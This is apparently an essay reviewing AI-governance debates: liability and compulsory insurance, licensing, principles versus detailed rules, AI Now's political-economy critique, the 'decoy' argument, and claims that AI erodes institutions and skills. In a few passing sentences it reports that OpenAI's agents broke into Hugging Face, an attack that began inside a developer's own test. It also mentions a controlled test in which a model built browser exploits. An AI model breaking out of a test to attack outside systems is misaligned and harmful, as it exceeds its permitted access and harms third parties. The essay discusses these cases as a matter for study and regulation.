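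Some opponents of regulation accept liability and say it is enough. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, answers two of them, the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks. Senator Josh Hawley had made the same argument to Marcus at a hearing in 2023, saying that agencies usually end up serving the industries they supervise and asking why the law shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. The law also had gaps; for instance, nobody knew whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protected chatbots. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation, as does Marcus, who points out that aviation has both.

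In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, to test which AI developers are judgment-proof, or unable to pay court-ordered damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily. Smaller start-ups could not, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to ask their investors for more money. Inability to pay is therefore not the main problem at the largest companies, at least for damage on that scale. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and rivals benefiting from safety research they did not pay for.

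### Compulsory insurance

One way to close the gap is to require the $300 million company to insure itself for the full $2 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The company would then save $80 million a year by using the safeguard, just as a rich company would, and the insurer would have its own reason to check that the safeguard works.

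This depends on how large the policy is and whether the insurer can tell careful clients from careless ones. If every developer pays the same premium, the company gains nothing from the safeguard. In what economists call moral hazard, it is then less careful than it was without insurance, when it at least had $12 million to save.

| The company's position | Yearly saving from the $20 million safeguard | Does it buy? |
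|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $2 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $300 million | $12 million | No |
| The same, with a $100 million policy priced on its own risk | $16 million | No |
| The same, with a $2 billion policy priced on its own risk | $80 million | Yes |
| The same, with a $2 billion policy at one price for all developers | Nothing | No |

Trout therefore thinks most insurance mandates would achieve little. If a law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn the right price only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that serve only the parent company, which would not change their incentives.

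Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophic risks, and would forbid them to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, and even smaller policies could cost 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year. The government would therefore have to push the developers to found a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint insurer if the developers refused.

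The precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on the results. It also has a monopoly on some of the insurance the law requires, which gives it more reason to invest in safety. In a competitive market, an insurer that spends money making a client safer may lose that client to a rival with a lower premium.

It is much less clear whether anyone can price AI risk. Insurers have done fairly well with dangers they recognized but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. Dangers they had not thought about, such as the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 and business closures in the pandemic, ruined some of them. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's risk from another's. *Operational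 Agency* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same industry, where broad, expensive policies gave way to specialized ones that reward particular security measures. It argues that AI insurance could develop the same way once developers document how their systems work and what safety features they have.

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that an insurer can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do, and can set premiums by the size of a company's operations. Size-based premiums might discourage a company from deploying a risky model too widely, but they would not reward it for buying safeguards. Refusing cover would give it a reason to buy them, provided the insurer knows which ones work. Trout admits that nearly everyone who knows this works for the developers, and hopes that a mutual insurer could borrow their engineers.

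Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not pay for the research. Trout acknowledges that nobody can insure against human extinction and that insurance does little about diffuse harms such as the slow decline of local newsrooms. Insurance depends on someone being able to sue, and in such cases it is hard to say who injured whom.

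### Licensing and duties before release

Under a licensing law, a regulator could refuse to let a company operate until it installed a required safeguard, regardless of how much money the company had or whether it expected to win in court. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) that licensing would also require the company to justify its system first, whereas the public now bears the risk of a dangerous system until someone proves harm.

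However, the regulator has to know what to require. Officials might insist on a $20 million safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster only from 5% to 4.5%, which prevents just $10 million of expected harm. Or they might accept a safeguard that does nothing, in which case the license would falsely reassure the public. The company knows far more about its model than the officials do, and it has a strong incentive to describe its existing precautions as sufficient.

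Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would license the engineers instead. Sharma thinks governments lack the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone and sometimes give in to the industry, and that people who sue technology companies seldom win. AI engineers would need a license to build commercial products, as doctors need one to practice, and the profession would set and enforce its own standards. An engineer whose manager refused to pay for the safeguard could then cite a professional duty. But the manager would still control the engineer's salary, and a new profession would need time to agree on good practice.

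Under another proposal, the government would still set limits, but private firms would do much of the supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government would set a target, such as a chance of disaster no higher than 1% a year, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target.

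Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licenses of regulators that miss the target, but failure is hard to detect when disasters are rare. A developer with a 5% yearly risk of disaster will, on average, have none in 19 years out of 20, so in most years its lax regulator will look as good as a strict one. Trout prefers insurance to such schemes because the insurance industry already exists and governments know how to regulate it.

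Duties before release are less demanding than a license, since the developer doesn't have to wait for permission. It might have to test the model, write down its reasons for thinking the model safe, and show them to an outside auditor. These duties would help a company that had never measured its risk, because it can't weigh a 5% chance of disaster it doesn't know about. But the $300 million company could run the tests, find and publish the 5% risk, and release the model anyway, unless the law also prohibited release at that level of risk. A duty that applied only at release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

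### Principles and detailed rules

A law can set a principle for developers to meet, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a detailed rule about what they must do, such as test for dangerous capabilities according to a particular protocol. Schuett and colleagues explain that detailed rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording without serving the purpose. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce, and companies find it harder to know what a principle requires.

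In the example, a detailed rule might require the $20 million safeguard. If someone invents an equally good one for $5 million, every company wastes $15 million a year until the government changes the rule. If attackers learn to get around the required safeguard, companies can keep complying with the rule even though the safeguard no longer protects anyone. Under a principle, a company could switch to the cheaper safeguard immediately and would have to replace one that stopped working. But it could also spend years arguing with the regulator about what "safe" means.

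Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. They assume that the risks are changing fast, that safety methods are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may want more detailed rules.

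The most doubtful part of the plan is the regulator's ability to carry it out. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials have little expertise or information, yet their approach requires them to challenge a leading laboratory's account of its own safety. They answer that governments should build this capacity urgently and that outside experts should help with oversight. Until that happens, each developer would decide what counts as safe under a principle, which is Wheeler's complaint about the White House accord. A few crude rules that an inexperienced official can check, such as a ban on releasing a model before outsiders have tested it, may be worth having early even if they become outdated.

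### Audits and disclosure without limits

Hartzog and colleagues think that lawmakers keep choosing four kinds of measures that look like regulation but change little: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, ethical codes that companies write for themselves, and giving individuals more control over their data. They do not oppose any of these, but they object that each leaves the company free to carry on as before, and that lawmakers who adopt one may feel they have finished.

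Hartzog and colleagues use facial recognition as their main example. While lawmakers and companies called for openness, ethical principles, less bias and consent, companies copied enormous numbers of faces from the internet to train their systems. Making the systems less biased did not settle whether the police should be able to identify anyone in a crowd, since a system that works equally well on every face may just be better at surveillance. Hartzog and colleagues argue that businesses turned similar measures in privacy law, such as audits and assessments, into paperwork that protected their existing business models.

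They recommend limits that a court or agency can enforce. Legislatures should ban some practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing. Companies should be liable when they knowingly or carelessly make it easier for others to cause harm, and executives should sometimes be held personally responsible. One precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Drizly, an online alcohol seller with poor data security, in which the agency imposed obligations on the chief executive as well as the company.

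The most interesting proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company from profiting at the expense of people who trust it. It could prohibit a company from designing an AI companion to keep a distressed teenager talking because long conversations are good for business. A disclosure rule would allow the same design as long as the company disclosed it. The duty also partly answers the objection that conduct rules cannot affect a company's incentives, because it makes one way of acting on those incentives unlawful. Courts would still have to decide when making a product engaging breaches the duty.

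Hartzog and colleagues are more convincing about why weak measures fail than about whether strong ones would work, since few AI companies have ever faced a duty of loyalty. They also accept disclosure as part of a broader set of measures. If the $300 million company must publish its 5% estimate, an insurer can use the figure to set a premium, and a victim's lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about the risk. Marcus is harsher, and compared the Trump administration's request for more disclosure from AI companies to asking criminals for a monthly report on their crimes.

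### Would only large companies survive?

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who champions open models, makes the best-known objection to developer liability. He argues that a model's creator cannot guarantee that it will never do harm, any more than the maker of a web browser or a word processor can. If the law holds creators responsible anyway, he says, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will be able to build general-purpose tools (quoted in Willison, 2024). Howard would regulate risky uses instead, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

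No developer can foresee every use, but liability need not depend on its doing so. A Connecticut bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination. It passed the state senate in 2024, then died under threat of a veto. As Hartzog and colleagues describe it, the duty covered known or foreseeable risks from uses that a developer intended or agreed to by contract. A developer that followed the bill's documentation rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

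The objection is stronger against strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Trout thinks insurance works best with strict liability, because a company that only has to match industry practice has no reason to improve on it. If no other developer buys the $20 million safeguard, a court may find that doing without it was reasonable. The choice is between a rule that small developers can manage and one that pushes the whole industry to become safer.

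Regulating uses has a gap of its own. It works on hospitals and courts, which obey the law, but a criminal who uses a model for fraud was already breaking it. Nor would it have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own test. (Whether the law should fix on models, uses or companies is a larger dispute.)

Another reply is to exempt small developers. The state laws already spare them the heaviest duties, and Trout's insurance mandate would cover only a few companies. *Operational Agency* recommends targeted help for small firms and open-source projects rather than weaker liability for everyone. An exemption protects competition, but it may well cover the company in the example that does not buy the safeguard. Without it, the company causes $100 million of expected harm a year and can pay for only $15 million. Strangers bear the other $85 million, in effect subsidizing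 the business.

Howard could answer that small developers also provide benefits nobody pays them for, such as publishing research and giving customers an alternative to the largest companies. If so, the public could support them directly. In the example, a grant of a little over $8 million a year would be enough to get the $300 million company to buy the safeguard, which would prevent $80 million of expected harm. Grants would work less well for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

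## The case that the industry's economics cause the harm

Liability, insurance and licensing would change what an AI company must do, but not who owns it, who invests in it or how large it is. Another group of critics thinks the harm starts with those three things. They argue that a few companies own the computing power, data and money that large-scale AI requires, and that the harm results from what these companies do to earn a return on them.

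The fullest version of the argument is *Artificial Power*, which Kak and West's AI Now Institute published in June 2025. The institute thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It expects the industry's current path to leave much of the public worse off "whether or not the technology even works well". For example, software that scores warehouse workers can harm them by making mistakes, but even accurate scores can harm them if their employer uses the scores to speed up the work and hold down pay.

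In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna combine this diagnosis with a deeper skepticism about the technology. They regard "AI" as a marketing term, and a chatbot as a machine that produces plausible text without understanding it. They write in the opening chapter that their main goal is "to inhibit the next tech bubble". Hype matters to them because investors fund data centers and employers cut staff based on what a product is supposed to do, so people can lose their jobs even if the product works badly.

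AI Now wrote in 2025 that the industry lacked a consistent revenue stream and that no profitable uses were on the horizon. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, has since noted rapid revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. That growth doesn't show that the companies are profitable, but it weakens AI Now's doubts, because customers are clearly paying. It does little to weaken the argument that the industry's economics cause harm, since a product that works gives its owner more power than one that doesn't.

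### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The largest cloud companies are also borrowing much more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue. The cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

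The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when a few companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Microsoft, for instance, invested in OpenAI and sold it cheap computing. OpenAI committed to buying billions of dollars' worth, and Microsoft took 20% of its revenue. If one company gets into trouble, the others lose an investment and a customer at once. The Bank also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, a benefit the critics seldom mention.

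A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the four companies and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (An Epoch AI newsletter gives a slightly lower figure, about two thirds.) OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from these companies.

The market for models is much more competitive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Quartz reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that Anthropic's best model was just 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor in March 2026.

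AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the second chapter of *Artificial Power*, argues that competition between models changes little because the winner still has to rent computing from the same cloud companies. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 announced a model that matched OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Cloud companies can charge more for computing if it stays scarce, and they sell more of it if models become cheaper to run, because people then use them more.

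### From a data center to a harm

A 100-megawatt data center can cost $1.4 billion before it serves its first customer, according to AI Now. To recover that money within five years, the owner would have to bring in $280 million a year on top of the cost of electricity and staff.

If a third of the machines stand idle, the owner gains from any use that brings in more than the cost of the extra electricity, even if it covers none of the cost of the building. A retailer's customer-service chatbot that brings in $10 million a year and uses $3 million of electricity is therefore worth running. If the chatbot also costs shoppers $12 million in wasted time and missed refunds, neither the retailer nor the data center's owner has to pay for that. Debt makes the owner more eager to find such uses, because interest is due whether or not there are customers.

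AI Now points out that the specialized machines are hard to use for anything else, so companies with enough market power have a strong reason to "make demand happen, rather than accept huge write-offs". Google added its AI model to its email and document subscriptions for businesses and raised the price. It also added the model to its search engine, where hundreds of millions of people encountered it without choosing to. Some employers press their programmers to use Microsoft's AI assistant.

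But people also take up AI without being pushed. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The weakest part of the argument is that nobody has measured how much of AI's spread comes from the owners' need for a return and how much from customers who want the product.

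Some of the harm falls on workers. AI companies hire people in poorer countries to label data and check what models produce, and the journalist Karen Hao describes their exploitation in *Empire of AI*. In richer countries, employers can blame AI for layoffs they had already planned or for moving jobs abroad.

Data centers may raise their neighbors' electricity bills. A power company may offer a data center a discount to win its business, then recover the money from other customers. It may also build lines and power plants for a data center that can soon leave, since AI Now reports that minimum contracts last only two years on average. In Georgia, six increases in less than two years raised ordinary customers' bills by 37%. AI Now attributes these increases to demand from data centers, but they also covered more expensive fuel and two nuclear reactors that had gone billions of dollars over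 budget.

ITIF, a Washington think tank friendlier to the industry, disputes the broader account in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them*. It says data centers are not among the three largest causes of rising electricity demand worldwide. It also argues that heavy power use is a policy problem only when it does concrete harm, such as raising household bills or making the grid less reliable. AI Now would presumably answer that it is describing exactly that harm.

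The last part of the argument is that the state, which is supposed to regulate the companies, increasingly supports them. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) calculates that federal policy let three companies avoid $50 billion in American taxes in 2025, leaving them more cash for data centers. The AI Now Institute lists other federal help, including direct investment in AI companies, tax credits and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. The institute wants the government to rule out a bailout now, because otherwise the public would share the owners' losses if the boom ended without sharing their gains if it lasted.

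In the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), the institute argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, helps companies get this support. If AGI is certain to arrive and somebody else will build it if America doesn't, a government has little reason to hesitate. (Whether the companies' lobbying then defeats the rules is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

### The five decoys

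Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, arguing that critics who debate models and rules are helping the industry. They call the industry's effort to build lasting networks of wealth and power the "Project of AI", and they see the technology as only one part of it. They use the term "decoy" for a topic that distracts people from those networks. Like a hunter's decoy, it also draws critics in and gets them to contribute to the project. They stress that this can happen even when nobody planned it.

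They describe five decoys. The ontological decoy is the argument over what AI is and what it can do. They say nobody can settle it because vagueness suits the companies, and that it also affects who gets funding. From 2023, many academics and charities had to present their work as being about AI, or critical of it, to win funding. By this standard, Bender and Hanna are also distracted by a decoy, because they spend much of their book on what chatbots can't do.

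The inevitability decoy is the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that people can only prepare for it or help shape it. Even asking local communities how they would like an AI system to work can reinforce this belief, because it treats the system's existence as settled. The disruption decoy is the debate over how many jobs AI will destroy. While economists argue about it, companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary restructuring, and power becomes more concentrated.

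The safety decoy covers any discussion of safety that deals with technical details and leaves out who owns and profits from the system. Vertesi and colleagues criticize talk of human extinction most strongly. They argue that executives who say AI could destroy humanity make their own companies look best placed to prevent it. The companies can then sponsor research and conferences, reassure the public and sell a product as the safe one, while still releasing models without effective guardrails.

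A danger can be real even if a company profits from talking about it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and research on preventing a repeat is useful whoever owns OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, draws a more sensible line between real safety concerns and what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She recommends the risk-assessment methods that other industries already use.

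A regulatory decoy is a rule that powerful companies want because it strengthens their position. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues compare this to the railroad owners who helped write laws that kept out newcomers. When Donald Trump returned to office and began removing AI rules, Altman went along with that too.

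They make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. It treats complex social harms as product faults that a company could fix under enough legal pressure, and it often lets the company assess its own system. They prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which names certain large companies as "gatekeepers" and governs how they deal with other firms. They also suggest stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and an end to some tax loopholes.

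This is a serious challenge to the case for licensing, because the agency Altman proposed looks much like the one Marcus wants. But a rule isn't bad just because a large company asked for it. The American state laws also don't fit the railroad pattern well, since they burden established companies most and largely spare newcomers.

### Could any evidence count against the decoy argument?

Vertesi and colleagues treat a company's opposition to a rule as a sign that it fears accountability, and a rule it asks for as a decoy. When regulators deal with one part of the network, they expect the rest to re-form out of sight. When a rival such as DeepSeek appears, they argue, the big companies may shut it out or turn its work to their own advantage. Vertesi and colleagues write that even attention to chatbot-assisted suicide, which they call a reprehensible harm, ends up "enrolled in the Project of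 AI".

Suppose a law made companion chatbots put distressed teenagers in touch with a counselor, and fewer of them died. Most parents would call the law a success, but on the strongest reading of the decoy argument, it would still have helped the industry by making its products more respectable. Anyone who counts this outcome in the argument's favor is making a judgment about what matters rather than a claim about what happens.

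A weaker, testable version of the argument is that debating models draws effort away from addressing the companies' economic power, and that rules on products leave the largest companies at least as dominant as before.

The evidence on the first claim is mixed at best. American courts found that Google held illegal monopolies in August 2024 and again in April 2025, when the argument over AI safety was loudest, though the first case began in 2020, before the boom. Testing the second claim would require comparing market shares and prices before and after a rule took effect. Vertesi and colleagues give examples instead, but they were writing a theoretical paper for fellow researchers, and they say they do not wish to denigrate work on particular harms.

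AI Now supports regulation. *Artificial Power* describes organized labor as the clearest way to resist the industry, but it also calls for "bright-line rules" against the most harmful uses, and for checks that companies do not run themselves. In June 2026 AI Now signed a letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, asking the Senate majority leader to reject a bill overriding state AI laws. The signatories wanted Congress to set a strong minimum standard and let the states add to it. Kak and West's position is that conduct rules are necessary but insufficient, which is much easier to defend than the claim that regulation is a decoy.

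### What would remain under different owners

If ownership causes the harm, different ownership should reduce it. The table gives a rough estimate for six harms.

| Harm | If many companies competed | If the public owned the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and fraud with AI | Remains, and may grow as more developers publish models | Remains while anyone abroad publishes models |
| Chatbots that keep lonely users talking | Remains, since rivals want the same users | Shrinks, unless officials judge the service by how much people use it |
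| Higher electricity bills near data centers | Remains, though smaller companies would win smaller discounts | Remains, or moves into taxes |
| AI added to products whose users don't want it | Shrinks, because customers can leave | Shrinks |
| One failure that stops banks, hospitals and schools together | Shrinks | Remains if there is a single public provider |
| Surveillance and unfair decisions by government | Remains | Remains, and may grow |

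Hacking is the clearest case of a harm that does not depend on market concentration. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Breaking up Microsoft would not help prevent such attacks, and a market with more developers might produce more models capable of them.

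Economics textbooks also teach that a monopolist charges more and sells less than competing firms would. So if a harm grows with AI use, competition would tend to increase it.

Governments could still misuse AI under public ownership. Two of AI Now's worst examples come from immigration enforcement, where it says officials use AI in ways that routinely violate legal norms, and from New York City's MyCity project, which spent millions of dollars on flawed AI. Private companies supplied the technology, but governments chose to use it. A state that owned the data centers could make the same choices, and there would be no private supplier to object.

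The argument contains two complaints that need different remedies. The first is that concentration gives a few companies the power to bundle products, bargain with utilities and pressure governments, which antitrust law is meant to address. The second is that privately funded AI is so expensive that its owners must find uses for it quickly. More competition would not relieve that pressure, because twenty companies with heavy debts would face it as much as five do.

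### When rules restrained large companies

Supporters of conduct rules can reply that such rules have worked on concentrated industries before. In 1970, when General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made most of the cars sold in the United States, Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90%. The companies protested and won several delays, but they fitted catalytic converters, and new cars became far cleaner without changes to the companies' ownership or size.

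Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and flying is very safe. Safety rules failed, though, when the US regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on the 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. That supports the complaint about self-assessment under the AI Act, but it suggests requiring independent inspection rather than making the company smaller.

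In both industries, regulators had something definite to look for, since a machine can measure exhaust and nobody can hide a plane crash. Electricity bills are also easy to measure, and a rule could require data centers to sign long contracts and pay for the power lines they need. AI Now itself cites a settlement in Indiana between data centers and a utility, which customers' advocates called a landmark, and a bill to protect households in Georgia. It also explains that such protection is hard to win because regulators often approve data centers' special contracts in hearings where nobody objects, with the terms blacked out.

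Kak and West could correctly answer that the 1970 law cleaned up the exhaust but did not change the carmakers' political influence or the country's dependence on cars. Conduct rules can reduce the harms that large companies do to their customers and neighbors. But if the harm is that a few companies hold so much power, rules that leave them just as powerful do not contain it.

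## The case that AI weakens institutions even when it works

Kak and West object to who controls AI. Two other arguments would apply even if ownership of AI were widely spread, the software worked as intended and nobody used it to commit a crime. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI erodes the skills and habits that courts, universities and newspapers depend on. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors argue that governments and markets will have less reason to serve people once they no longer need people's work.

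### What counts as an institution

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine or education. In this sense, an institution is what people inside and outside an organization, such as a hospital or newspaper, expect of it. Journalists, for example, commit to telling the truth, so a newspaper that prints an error ought to publish a correction. If it stops publishing corrections, it still has its offices and staff, but readers have less reason to believe it.

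Institutions in this sense survive because people learn their roles from one another, give reasons for their decisions and sometimes challenge the rules. Hartzog and Silbey think AI interferes with all of this "when used according to its design". They borrow the term "affordance" for a use that an object's design encourages, such as lifting a coffee mug to drink. In their view, AI's design encourages people to hand over tasks, stop asking for reasons and deal with a machine instead of one another.

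### Expertise, decisions and isolation

They first argue that AI erodes expertise. When an experienced employee leaves, a successor normally learns the job from them and adapts it. If software does the job, nobody learns it. Staff lose practice when the software gets things right, and somebody still has to find and repair its mistakes. Students who let a chatbot do their reading and drafting skip the work that would have made them experts.

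Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces an original idea. That claim looks weaker after AI's recent proofs in mathematics, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because people have more reason to hand work over to AI as it improves.

They also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions. For example, the tax office might demand $100,000 from you because an AI system found the debt, though no official can explain how. Or a judge might impose a much longer sentence than the prosecutor asked for because a program calculated that it best balances deterrence and rehabilitation. Even if both answers are correct, neither you nor the defendant can contest the reasoning, and nobody can tell whether the next person will get the same treatment.

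Automation also removes people who might refuse to go along. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. Journalism depends on reporters having a milder form of the same courage to ask questions that powerful people would rather not answer.

The remaining charge is that AI isolates people. People learn to handle disagreement by working with others, and a chatbot that flatters them gives them no practice. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. They also fear that large amounts of cheap AI text will draw readers' attention away from news reporting and make them less willing to trust any of it.

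Much of their evidence, however, concerns AI that works badly. They cite a Food and Drug Administration system that reportedly invented studies, and an algorithm that falsely accused about 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud. Testing and liability could reduce failures like these. The tax and sentencing cases fit the thesis better, but they are hypothetical, and a legislature could forbid officials from relying on decisions they cannot explain. Isolation is harder to legislate against, because a student who prefers a chatbot to a teacher has done nothing wrong.

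### What happens to skill when people use AI

Researchers have started to test the claim that AI weakens expertise. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with no AI. The chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026).

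Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI's effects on the mind, emphasizes that passive users did especially badly. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were struggling may have relied on it more.

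The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. Making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The help may have weakened their skills, or people who were already bad at the puzzles may have asked for more of it.

AI can also improve learning. In a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues, cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), an AI tutor outperformed active learning in a classroom. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found that effects on unaided ability ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though none of the studies in the review randomly assigned who did it.

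These experiments mostly concern people learning something new. Hartzog and Silbey's fear for the professions is closer to deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in several clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

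The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both should have fallen if the doctors had lost skill.

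There is good evidence that an AI that hands out answers can leave learners worse off in the short run. It is much less clear that experienced professionals lose their skills over the years, or that their institutions suffer if they do. Some lost skills matter little, such as accountants' ability to do long division. Unaided skill matters most where someone has to check the AI's work or take over when it fails. In the Turkish trial, a change of design prevented most of the damage, which suggests that it isn't inevitable.

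### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026) that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to compare it with institutions that work as they are supposed to, such as courts that give careful reasons and universities devoted to free inquiry, but many people face something worse. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between a chatbot's flawed advice and no advice. Perlman would weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI separately.

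The legal scholar Paul Horwitz admires the article in a review for Jotwell (2026), a site where law professors recommend one another's work, but he thinks people had stopped respecting institutional roles before chatbots arrived and that AI is speeding up the decline. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz also notes that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman used Claude to draft the reply.

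If Horwitz is right, restricting AI would slow the decline without reversing it. Hartzog and Silbey partly agree, writing that institutions have been fragile for some time and that removing AI would not necessarily repair them. Their disagreement with Perlman is therefore partly about how to act under uncertainty. Horwitz suggests that they consider the loss of these institutions so grave and permanent that society should take precautions without waiting for the cost-benefit analysis.

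A prediction that AI will destroy institutions should still be testable. It would be wrong if some courts and universities used AI heavily for ten years and kept their expertise and the public's trust as well as similar ones that did not. Hartzog and Silbey propose no such test, and they argue that AI undermines an institution whether the AI is right or wrong, so it is hard to see what they would count as success. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, instead predicts that the university will survive AI, though in a form that academics may not like.

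Hartzog and Silbey still see a role for law. They warn that without rules, the only outcome left is "institutional dissolution". They want reforms to elections and to the way companies are run, and outright bans on some practices, including facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. But neither ban would stop a student from outsourcing an essay to AI or a judge from deferring to it.

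Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discussed this gap between a sweeping diagnosis and modest remedies, as well as the case for using tools built for one institution instead of general-purpose AI. A school system could follow that advice without a new law by buying only AI tutors that give hints.

### Gradual disempowerment

Hartzog and Silbey worry about what AI does to the people inside institutions, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about institutions no longer needing people. In their account, governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has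 ever seen it disappear.

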